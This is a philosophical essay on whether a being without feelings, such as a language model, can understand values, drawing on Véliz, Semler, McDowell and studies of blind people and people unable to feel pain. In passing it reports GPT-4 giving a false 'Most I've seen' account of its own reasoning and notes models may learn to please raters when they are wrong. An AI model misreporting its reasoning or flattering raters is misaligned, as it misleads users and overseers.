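The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno starts from what an onlooker feels, such as anger at the teacher. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) reports that Rodogno thinks people can use the concept of wrongness correctly only if they have mastered when certain emotions are warranted. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light from anything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp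 why one colour is calming and another tiring, because that depends on how the colours look.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, starts from what the victim feels. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz argues that neither a zombie nor a computer program could be a moral agent, roughly as follows:

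1. To act for a moral reason, such as the fact that reading aloud humiliates the boy, you must understand what it is to be hurt.
2. Only a being that has felt pleasure or pain can understand what it is to be hurt.
3. Zombies and computer programs have never felt anything.
4. So they cannot act for moral reasons, however well they behave.

In one of Véliz's examples, a zombie steps off a woman's foot when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. For an AI that feels nothing, she writes, values would at most be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. She requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, not the same experience, so someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

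Véliz also argues, following Hume, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. This argument concerns caring about a value, so one could accept it and still think a zombie understands why it should step off someone's foot.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons without relying on feeling. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about their paper, they argue that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be reduced to a complete list of principles. It can't be, so no machine can exercise it. The philosophers leave open what judgement requires instead, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts until they fit together.

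The post replies that machine learning avoids the problem, because a program can infer its own principles from many examples. The development of language models has since supported this reply, because nobody wrote down the rules by which they discuss dilemmas. Semler adds that if the trouble is that morality can't be reduced to rules, the problem concerns how engineers program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

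Véliz has a related worry about proxies. A programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The algorithm would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but eventually another case will come up that the instructions don't cover. Developers don't write such instructions for each case a language model might have to handle, but the raters' scores used in post-training are proxies too. Her claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons has held up less well. People now change chatbots' answers every day by giving them reasons, although just insisting often works too.

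### A robot that feels nothing

Semler imagines a group of philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability they like except phenomenal consciousness. Semler goes through the abilities the robot would need and argues that it could have all of them.

A robot would need beliefs and desires in order to act. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to pack her passport for a trip to Zurich, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. The robot would also need moral concepts. You can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, if you know that it is rough. Semler thinks you can likewise have the concept of a promise without knowing how it feels when someone breaks one. Pain is a harder case, but we already think about other people's pain without feeling it. The robot could know that people in pain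 want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do.

The robot would then need to respond to moral reasons. If it were dividing money between two people and learned that one had stolen from the other, it would have to count the theft as a reason and change the division. Finally, it would need to understand morality. Hills's list of six abilities does not mention feeling, and Semler points out that all six involve reasoning and explaining.

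Semler argues against Rodogno that the blind woman could learn that blue calms people and, from neuroscience, why it does. She might guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. Semler also points out that everyone's moral understanding extends beyond their own experience. Most people have never been refugees but can understand why it matters that someone is one. We can also see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

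These examples work well against the view that you must have had an experience to understand its moral importance, but less well against Véliz, who requires less than that. Everyone in Semler's examples has felt something, and a person who thinks about an octopus can start from her own pain. Semler concedes that her conclusion is partly speculative, because no known being understands morality without being conscious. But she asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain would help anyone understand morality more broadly.

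It is hard to explain why having felt pain would help with morality in general. For example, it doesn't obviously help you see why rigging an election is wrong. But opponents have a reason to think that knowing pain is bad might not be enough to understand it. A being that has never felt anything knows this only because others told it, just as Eleanor, in Hills's example, took Mary's word that farming is cruel. It might use the sentence "pain is bad" correctly and still have no way of its own to see that it is true.

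Semler's case also depends on functionalism at two points. The first is her account of concepts, which she says is functional, meaning that it leaves out consciousness. The second is her account of beliefs. Her examples are unfelt beliefs in conscious people, and it is a further step to say that something with no experiences could have beliefs. Searle rejected that step because he held that an unconscious state is mental only if it is the kind of thing its owner could become conscious of. Semler replies that none of the most popular theories of belief seems to require consciousness, but one of those theories is functionalism.

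Semler also describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She finds it hard to see what the zombie is missing. But a zombie by definition does everything that a person with moral understanding does, so the example can't show whether doing all that amounts to understanding. Readers who already think it does will agree with Semler, but Véliz will not.

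Semler's argument doesn't require functionalism about the whole mind, though. If zombies are possible, consciousness isn't purely a matter of function, but understanding still might be. Her argument also doesn't imply that existing chatbots understand anything. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz and Hills supervised, she argues that AI systems at the time had no beliefs or desires and showed only minimal moral competence.

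### Someone who has never suffered

In the 1980s, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, also called Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physical science leaves out some facts, though he later changed his mind.

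A similar argument applies to suffering. It concerns a hypothetical person, Nora, who knows every scientific fact about suffering but has never been in pain, afraid or lonely.

1. Nora already knows every scientific fact about suffering.
2. When she first suffers, she learns something.
3. What she learns is part of why suffering is bad.
4. So until then she did not fully grasp why suffering is bad.

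Most people accept that Mary learns something, but they disagree about what. If she learns a fact, as Jackson originally thought, then Nora lacked a piece of information, perhaps the most important piece. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains only abilities, such as imagining, remembering and recognising red. On that view, Nora resembles someone who has read everything about cycling but can't ride a bicycle. Other philosophers, including Brian Loar, think that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, someone who has read that it is 41 degrees outside and then opens the door learns nothing new about the temperature but now thinks about it differently.

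If Loar is right, Nora already had all the reasons why suffering is bad. Her new way of thinking about them might make her more willing to help people, but that would be a change in how much she cares. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, she lacked a useful ability. Véliz describes how people imagine the consequences of what they might do and flinch at the thought of causing someone serious injury. Nora couldn't do this. She could still compare two harms by looking at what people give up to avoid them and how long the effects last. This would be slow, but she might often get the right answer and be able to explain it.

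The argument is most troubling if Nora lacks a fact. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who thinks it matters that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt feels like. Nora could know that someone was hurt, and she could learn how much by asking, as doctors do when they ask patients to rate their pain. But if asked why a migraine matters, most people would eventually say "because it hurts", and anyone who has been hurt can see why the explanation stops there. Nora can give the same answer, but she has only other people's word that hurting matters. This looks like a gap in her understanding of suffering.

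The gap probably doesn't extend to all values. The reasons it is wrong to break a promise to a dead friend mostly don't depend on how anyone feels, so someone who has never suffered could grasp most of them. Cruelty is harder for Nora, because the teacher's behaviour is wrong largely because of the boy's distress.

Semler says that everyone in the debate about Jackson's Mary seems to accept that Mary has the concept of red before she leaves the room. They may well accept that she has a concept of red, but many of those who agree with Loar add that she acquires a second one when she sees the color. Semler's own distinction between thinking of pain from the inside and from the outside allows for a second concept. Semler and her critics disagree about whether morality requires being able to think of pain from the inside.

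### The outsider and the word "cruel"

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) gives a different reason to doubt that understanding values can be purely intellectual. He compares kindness to perception. A kind person sees that her friend is in trouble and skips a party to talk to him. She may not think of this as kindness, only as the thing to do. McDowell doubts that anyone could write down what she knows as a set of rules, because however careful the rules, a case would turn up where following them mechanically seemed wrong.

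McDowell also thinks she doesn't weigh the party against her friend's trouble. For a fully virtuous person, competing reasons are "silenced", so that in this situation they don't count as reasons at all. Someone who sees the trouble but is tempted by the party has a clouded view of the situation. So he wouldn't cleanly separate understanding what kindness requires from caring about it.

Two years later, McDowell applied these ideas to someone outside a community who tries to learn one of its value words. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes the central passage and later versions of the argument by Margaret Little, Simon Kirchin and Debbie Roberts. Put together, they go roughly like this:

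1. Cruel acts have nothing in common that we can describe without using evaluative words.
2. An outsider who doesn't engage with the concern behind the word has only non-evaluative descriptions to work from.
3. To apply a word to new cases, you have to see what the old ones have in common.
4. So the outsider cannot reliably apply "cruel" to new cases.

Little's examples are a kick aimed at a dog, a joke at the expense of someone easily hurt, and a party invitation the host forgot to send. All three might be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't being cruel. Little thinks we can't say what the three share, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the idea of cruelty. Small details also matter, as in Kirchin's example of refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it. Refusing might be cruel, but if the chocolate might rot her teeth, it could be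 kind. But if someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder.

The argument opposes a popular account of words like "cruel". *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* explains that Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare split the meaning of such words into a description of certain qualities and the speaker's approval or disapproval of them. If "cruel" worked like that, an outsider could learn the description and ignore the disapproval. McDowell doubts that we can always separate the two.

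McDowell explains how people do manage to apply such words by starting from an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. A man who has learned to add two writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. His answers up to 1,000 fitted both the rule we had in mind and a different one. McDowell thinks our confidence that people won't do this rests on what we share with them, which, in a passage he quotes from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, includes "routes of interest and feeling, modes of response, senses of humour". A child who sees a few examples of cruelty and hears some talk about why they are cruel can go on to recognise new ones because she is already like her teachers in these ways.

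### The reply that a learnable word needs a pattern

Philip Pettit, Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, who devised the Mary thought experiment, replied to arguments of this kind. They pointed out that we learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common except that the word applied to them, we would have nothing to learn and could not apply the word to new cases. So there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

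*Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, the chapter that makes this case, gives an example of how complicated the link between plain facts and moral verdicts might be. We hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first view. The verdict changes each time because we learn another plain fact about what happened.

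McDowell's defenders can accept that each verdict depends on the facts of the case, because it doesn't follow that all cruel acts have some fact or combination of facts in common. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) defends a limited version of this view against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The view leaves open how people learn the word "cruel", which McDowell explains by their shared human nature. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can ask what that nature responds to. A child's brain takes in sights and sounds and somehow arrives at "cruel", so there must be some systematic relation between them. That relation might depend on human concern, in which case an outsider could perhaps learn the word by studying the people who use it.

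Another objection, from Väyrynen, is that value words aren't the only ones that are hard to define in other terms. We can't define "horse" or "red" without circularity either, and biologists use words for body parts that don't match any one set of genes or cells. If so, the difficulty of defining "cruel" in neutral terms is no evidence that you need a particular concern to use it. Väyrynen also notes that McDowell claimed only that there may be no neutral pattern, which is much weaker than claiming there isn't one.

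McDowell's point about teaching is probably the strongest part of his case, but it is mainly about learning from very few examples. A child can learn "cruel" quickly because she already shares so much with her teachers. A language model doesn't share their upbringing or their bodies, but it is trained on far more text than any child could read. The additional examples might make up for what it doesn't share with people.

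### What a language model's success would show

Language models seem to offer the first experimental test in this debate. If a model with no concern for anyone applied "cruel" correctly to situations unlike any in its training text, this would show that using the word well doesn't require sharing the concern behind it. But we would need an independent reason to think that the model has no such concern.

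A language model's success wouldn't prove that Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right about a neutral pattern. Unlike McDowell's outsider, who has only neutral descriptions, the model trains on insiders' conversations, in which people call a remark heartless or insist that it was only a joke. It could learn "cruel" from its connections with other evaluative words. Nor would its success refute McDowell, who writes that we understand a virtuous person's actions when we can "share, or at least comprehend" how she sees the situation. A model might do something like comprehending without sharing.

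A better test would train a network on descriptions of acts with all evaluative words removed, each labeled by whether competent speakers would call the act cruel. The training set might include beatings and insults but no cases of leaving someone out. Researchers would then test the network on the forgotten party invitation. Success on many new kinds of cruelty would be good evidence for a learnable pattern, although a defender of McDowell could reply that the network had inferred the speakers' concern from the labels.

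Failure would show less, because the network might have had too few examples, or the descriptions might have left out something important, such as whether the host had forgotten the guest before. Failure would support McDowell only if networks kept failing on "cruel" no matter how many examples they had, while similar networks learned equally complicated neutral words.

Even a network that did well might only have learned its own society's verdicts, like one trained on the opinions of slave-owners. A harder test is whether it could identify its society's moral mistakes. In Elizabethan London, crowds paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear. Someone who understood why it was cruel to beat a servant might have seen that the bear was suffering too, and some people at the time did.

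### Values that depend on human responses

Some values seem to depend on how people respond to things. It is hard to see how a joke could be funny if no one could ever find it funny. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent, and McDowell and David Wiggins have defended a similar view of values in general.

On the simplest version, a joke is funny if it tends to amuse suitable people in suitable conditions. Someone with no sense of humour could then find out what is funny by keeping records at a comedy club. She would be tracking people's amusement without being amused herself, much as a nurse can track a patient's pain from his face and pulse without feeling it.

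On another version, a joke is funny if it deserves amusement. The records aren't enough to settle that, because people also laugh when they are drunk or when their boss tells the joke. The record-keeper could learn to discount those laughs, but people arguing about a joke eventually run out of reasons and say something like "But don't you see?" McDowell thinks that arguments about values often end this way too, and that they can still be about something real. Someone who has never been amused can't respond by looking again and finding the joke funny, and can at most predict that others will.

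Rodogno's claim about wrongness belongs to this second version. He says that we must learn to tell when emotions such as anger are warranted. That is different from having the emotions, since a judge can conclude that a victim's anger is justified without being angry herself. So Rodogno needs a further premise, that only beings who have these emotions can learn when they are warranted. His example of a blind woman is meant to make this premise plausible, but she can learn a great deal about colour from people who see it.

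Some values also depend on someone else's response rather than the judge's. The boy's humiliation is bad because of how he feels, not because of how an onlooker feels about it. Whether a promise still binds is up to the person who received it. In both cases, someone can judge correctly by learning what another person feels or has decided. The argument that a judge needs her own response is strongest for values like humour and beauty, where she usually relies on that response to tell whether something is funny or beautiful.

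The two versions also differ on what post-training does. If a good answer is simply one that suitable people tend to approve of, training a model on their ratings teaches it to track good answers directly. If a good answer is one that deserves their approval, the ratings are only evidence of which answers are good, and the model may learn to please raters when they are wrong.

### Bodies, life histories and Kant

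Some philosophers think that understanding values takes more than feeling. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, whom Semler quotes, say that moral agents understand "in a holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense, the fabric of moral life". Véliz also suspects that feeling requires a body something like ours, with a heart that beats faster with excitement and skin that gets goose bumps. Semler answers that most people wouldn't meet Wallach and Vallor's standard, since they often find their own moral judgements confusing. But she agrees with them that moral understanding involves seeing how reasons and actions connect.

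The standard is more plausible as an account of how people learn. Embarrassment makes your face hot, and a child who has blushed in front of a class can more easily understand what the teacher did to the boy. This doesn't show that having a body is the only way to understand it. A supporter of Wallach and Vallor would need to name something about the boy's situation that no description could convey to a being without a body. The obvious candidate is the feeling of blushing, which leads back to Nora.

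Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on who makes it and the life they have lived. If a widow tells you to visit your dying father because you will regret it if you don't, her words carry weight that the same words in a stranger's greeting card would not. Sparrow thinks this is why machines can offer only a shallow imitation of ethics. But the widow's authority is different from her understanding. A young nurse who has never lost anyone might understand just as well why you should go, even if you would be less inclined to listen to her.

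Semler agrees that a being without feelings would be unsuited to some roles. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she argues that we may sometimes prefer a conscious decision-maker to an unconscious one, even if both are full moral agents. Her reasons concern relationships and some kinds of responsibility, and she says they don't depend on humans being better at making moral decisions.

People who think that morality doesn't depend on feeling can draw on Immanuel Kant, who held that its demands come from reason. The University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* describes a 2025 paper by Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu that applies Kant's ideas to AI. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems are not moral agents, but argues that they could still act in line with Kant's principles. In Kant's ethics, you act on a maxim, a rule such as "I will break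 a promise whenever it suits me", and you test it by asking whether everyone could act on it. Critics object that such rules ignore circumstances, such as whether a promise was made under duress. Some Kantians answer that people use practical judgement to decide which circumstances belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the networks behind language models, do something similar because they are sensitive to context.

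That is true of transformers, but it is not enough for practical judgement. Suppose a robber in a red coat holds a gun to a man's head, and the man promises to pay him next week. A transformer can take account of the gun, but it can just as easily take account of the coat. Practical judgement means knowing that only the gun matters. A model may learn this in training, and testers can check by removing the gun in one version of the story and changing the colour of the coat in another.

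## People who know colour without sight and pain without feeling it

Nora, who has never suffered, and the blind woman with the light-detecting device are imaginary, but some real people are fairly similar to them. Psychologists have tested how well people blind from birth understand colour, and how well the rare people who grow up unable to feel physical pain understand it. Their results are better evidence than intuitions about Nora, or about Mary in her black-and-white room.

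In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who already knew that colours belong to physical things and that only eyes can detect them. John Locke would not have expected this. He argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could get a blind person to understand colour. She might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think that "yellow" meant how they feel to the touch.

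### Bananas and stop signs

Much of the later research comes from the laboratory of Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) had 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people judge how similar verbs were in meaning, using 2,041 word pairs. Both groups treated staring as longer and more intense than peeking, and knew that a flash comes and goes while a glow is steady.

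In 2021, the group published a study of colour. About twenty blind and twenty sighted adults named the usual colours of everyday things and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two things of the same kind were to be the same colour. The blind participants knew fewer of the colours. In this line of research, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. But both groups thought two lemons were more likely to match than two cars, and both expected stop signs to match, since their colour serves a function. For familiar objects, the blind group's ratings differed slightly less between natural things and cars than the sighted group's did. For invented objects, which nobody had seen, the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

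In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. The blind participants were almost the opposite of Eleanor, who had a verdict about eating meat but couldn't extend it to fish. They often didn't know what colour bananas are, but they knew what to expect of an object they had never heard of, which matters more by Hills's standard.

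Locke could grant all this and still say that blind people don't know what red looks like. Knowing why stop signs are the same colour is largely knowing about road signs and the people who make them. Blind people may also make less use of the colour facts they know. In an earlier experiment, blind participants who correctly said that bananas are yellow were still less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar things were. Similarly, someone might correctly say that loyalty matters but never let it affect a judgement.

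### Fur on a hippopotamus

Blind people might learn what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey. Or they might learn what kind of animal an elephant is and infer its appearance from that. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested both explanations in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. Twenty blind and 20 sighted adults sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour, among other tasks. Another 35 sighted people provided a comparison.

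The correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sortings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture but only 0.35 for colour. If the blind group had learned mainly from hearsay, they should have matched the sighted group most closely on colour, which is the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two but gave long and inconsistent labels for their shape piles.

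The mistakes are even more informative, because they suggest that the blind participants inferred some of their answers. Half of them said that a hippopotamus has fur, and 30% said the same of elephants. Presumably nobody had told them so, but it is a sensible conclusion if you know that these animals are mammals and that most mammals are furry. Similar reasoning would explain why 55% of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, against 20% of the sighted group. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

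Someone who had only absorbed which words go together might also give a hippo fur, without any inference, because "hippo" turns up in many of the same sentences as "lion". Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), looked for more direct evidence of reasoning by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, there was a reason for one object to be colourful.

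Both groups gave that object more colours, by about the same margin. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. The two groups' explanations differed more. One sighted person said of fairy-tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind person said such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

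Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. The model also gave more colours to objects with a reason to be colourful, and its estimates correlated with people's at about 0.5. Its explanation that illustrations make fairy tales more engaging was sensible, but its explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase sighted people write. The model had never seen a manual, so the phrase can't be a true account of how it reached its answer.

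Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a theory of why objects are colourful or relies on its enormous memory. It correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, which are arbitrary facts that blind people tend to miss. For a system that has read so much, getting such facts right is weak evidence of understanding. Mistakes like the furry hippo would be better evidence. Suppose a model said that a promise lapses when the person who received it dies, because nobody is left to be let down. It would be wrong about the burned letters, but the mistake would follow from a real point about what promises are for. A tester would still need to check that the model had not read the argument somewhere.

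### Judging pain without having felt it

Pain is closer to the subject of values than colour is, because suffering is a large part of what makes cruelty bad. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which the nerve fibres that carry pain signals do not work. According to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the paper by The Neurocritic, the 12 patients did not grimace or try to pull away when tested with pinpricks, hard pinches and a temperature of 50°C on the skin.

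The patients first rated how much described events would hurt someone else, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings did not differ from those of the control group, and they recognised pain from facial expressions about as well. They then watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, without seeing the injured person's face or hearing a cry. The patients rated the pain in these clips lower and less consistently than the controls did, and the clips upset them less.

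The patients matched the controls on the questionnaire, which is a little surprising because it contained no faces or cries either. They may have learned from conversation that drilling a tooth without a painkiller is very painful. Nobody had told them how much that particular gymnast's fall hurt, so they had to estimate it, and they had less experience to estimate from. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests a useful test for language models. A tester could describe the teacher humiliating the boy with a stammer in two versions, one that mentions his tears and one that leaves out his reaction. A model that identified cruelty only in the first version would be relying on his tears.

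Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings, also judged others' pain to be worse. The controls showed no such link. Perhaps people who feel no pain themselves need to care about others to notice how badly others are hurt, in which case caring can help a person understand. Or some patients may have just given high numbers on every scale.

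Danziger and other colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls as they watched injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the sight of pain activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex in both groups. Some researchers had taken activity there as a sign that observers replay the pain in their own pain circuits, but the patients had no such pain to replay. In the patients only, higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. They may therefore have reached similar judgements by a partly different route, which would be a modest human example of multiple realisation.

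No independent group seems to have published a replication of either study, and the condition is so rare that one would be hard to arrange. Finding no difference between 12 patients and the controls is also weak evidence that there is none. Related experiments have temporarily dulled pain in ordinary people, with mixed results. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (2021), 45 people had a fake painkilling gel on one hand, and it did not reduce their empathy for people with injured hands. But *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) reports the effect in its title. Neither experiment can replace the patient studies, because the participants had felt pain all their lives.

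Unlike Nora, the patients can be frightened, lonely or bereaved, and Jarrett suggests that they may have drawn on that kind of pain when they watched the clips. Their results are therefore compatible with Véliz's view, which requires only some experience of pleasure or pain. They count against the stricter view that you can recognise only the kinds of hurt you have felt, although the results for the clips of accidents give that view some support.

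One patient had an experience close to Nora's first day of suffering. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a woman born unable to feel pain who broke her pelvis, apparently during a painless labour. Four months after the birth, she reported electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing when she walked. She now says that her hip "hurts". Wheeler and colleagues believe her, but warn that descriptions of pain have limited value from someone who had never felt it before. They were studying her nerves, so they did not pursue whether she now thinks differently about other people's pain.

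### The octopus on the telegraph line

Blind people learn about colour from words that already mean something to them. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a language model lacks this advantage. In their view, meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn that relation.

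Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who telegraph each other. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages are about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one castaway in place of the other. Bender and Koller expected the deception to fail when the castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult.

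That prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In the paper's version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch. All that remains of the argument is the intuition that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, which people who reject Searle's Chinese Room argument will probably not share.

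One reply is that words can have meaning without a link to things in the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning, because much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. This is more plausible for "promise" than for "coconut", because much of what "promise" means lies in its connections with trust, release and blame, and there is no object to point at. On their view, the fact that a model was trained only on text doesn't settle whether it captures meaning. Researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

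The usual objection comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. A model's training text is far richer than a dictionary, but it is still all words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some connection with the world is necessary but deny that it has to come through the senses. Linking the word "dog" to a mental picture of a dog doesn't help by itself, because something must still explain why the picture is about dogs. For the same reason, training a model on photographs is neither necessary nor sufficient. They argue that the connection can come from the model's history, especially the raters' scores in post-training. If the raters favour true answers, the model's internal states can acquire the function of tracking the world.

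This argument is harder to make for values than for dogs. A rater can check a claim about dogs against a dog, but has no such independent check for an answer about loyalty, so the model's states might track only the rater's approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that connecting a model's states to the world would not show that the model understands anything.

### Comparing models' ratings with people's

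Some researchers have tried to measure which parts of a concept a model can get from text. Psychologists have long asked people to rate words, for example on how pleasant "funeral" is or how strongly it involves smell. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023, final version 2025), by Qihui Xu and colleagues, compared such ratings with models' ratings. The models came close to people on emotion and on how easily a word calls up a mental image, but did worse on the senses and bodily movement. The study also included models trained on both images and text. Xu and colleagues suggest that partial access to the senses might be enough, since a model's similarity to people may not increase in proportion to its sensory training.

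The emotional ratings are only weak evidence that a model understands values. A model can learn from what people write that "cruelty" is very unpleasant, much as the patients could know that a drilled tooth is agony. Rating the word does not require the model to recognise cruelty in a new situation where nobody has used the word.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses a more open task, in which people or models list properties that go with an abstract word. Earlier research had found that people's lists include plenty of bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. In two experiments with this task, 21 models differed from people by a large and consistent margin. However, the researchers also examined Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features, and found some features that correspond to these kinds of experience. So the gap may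 be in performance more than in competence. A model may represent the link between an abstract concept and a bodily feeling but not mention it when asked for a list, perhaps because it was trained to give tidy definitions.

### What a language model has to build on

Blind people have more than language to draw on. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted participants conveyed words with silent gestures, and for "banana" people in both groups might begin by pretending to peel one. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* suggests that touch is one way blind people make up for missing sight. They also have ordinary human brains. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that people born blind have brain networks specialised for living things, even though they judge the similarity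 of birds differently from sighted people. A model trained only on text has none of this, and adding photographs to its training supplies only part of it.

Defenders of language models can reply that blind people must have learned about colour from language, because colour can't be heard or touched. Blind people have even learned some of its odder associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

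This is the best reason to take the comparison with language models seriously. But the blind participants brought a lot of other knowledge to what they heard. The one who said that colours grab a child's attention knew from experience what childhood is like and what it is for something to grab your attention, and learned from other people that colours do this. A text-only model would have to learn about childhood and attention from text as well. It might manage, since people write about both constantly, but studies of blind people can't show that it would.

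The pain studies are even less reassuring about a model without feelings. The patients had known fear and probably grief, yet they rated pain lower than other people did when they could not see a face or hear a cry. In the same situation, a model that feels nothing would have to rely entirely on what people have written about their own hurt.

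## People who judge morally with unusual emotions or empathy

The patients who cannot feel pain still have most other emotions, so they are only a partial test of the idea that understanding values requires feeling. People with unusual emotions or empathy are a more direct test. If some of them understand right and wrong about as well as anyone else, people can reach moral understanding in more than one way, and it is harder to insist that an AI must reach it in the usual way. Philosophers have mostly argued about autism and psychopathy, and neuroscientists have added patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps people use emotion in making decisions.

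"Empathy" has two meanings in these arguments. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else feels, and affective empathy is feeling something in response. A con man needs cognitive empathy to tell which widow is lonely, but he doesn't need affective empathy.

### Kennett's argument from autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue against Hume. People often blame a lack of empathy for psychopaths' indifference to right and wrong. Kennett thought that autistic people lack empathy even more conspicuously. Yet some of them seem to become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents", a phrase quoted in the blog post *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010). So a lack of empathy can't fully explain psychopaths' indifference. Kennett concluded that Kant was closer to the truth, because these autistic people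 have a concern to act on good reasons, which psychopaths lack.

Suppose an autistic man jokes about a colleague's accent and can't tell from her face that he has hurt her until someone tells him. He remembers objecting when people mocked the way he walks, decides he can't consistently object to that while making his own jokes, and stops. He can explain why he stopped, and he sees that the same reason applies to jokes about a stammer. On Kennett's account, he could do all this by caring about consistency, without feeling anything on his colleague's behalf.

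But he may well have felt awful as soon as he knew. Semler cites the philosopher Elisa Aaltola, who argues that autistic people have trouble reading others but do feel for them, whereas psychopaths read others well but feel little for them. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy rather than skill at reading people, which is almost the reverse of Kennett's conclusion. If Aaltola is right about autism, the man's case shows only that someone can be a moral agent without quickly sensing what others feel. In 1996, the psychologist James Blair found that autistic children could tell moral rules from conventional ones, even if they failed tests of whether they could work out what another person believes.

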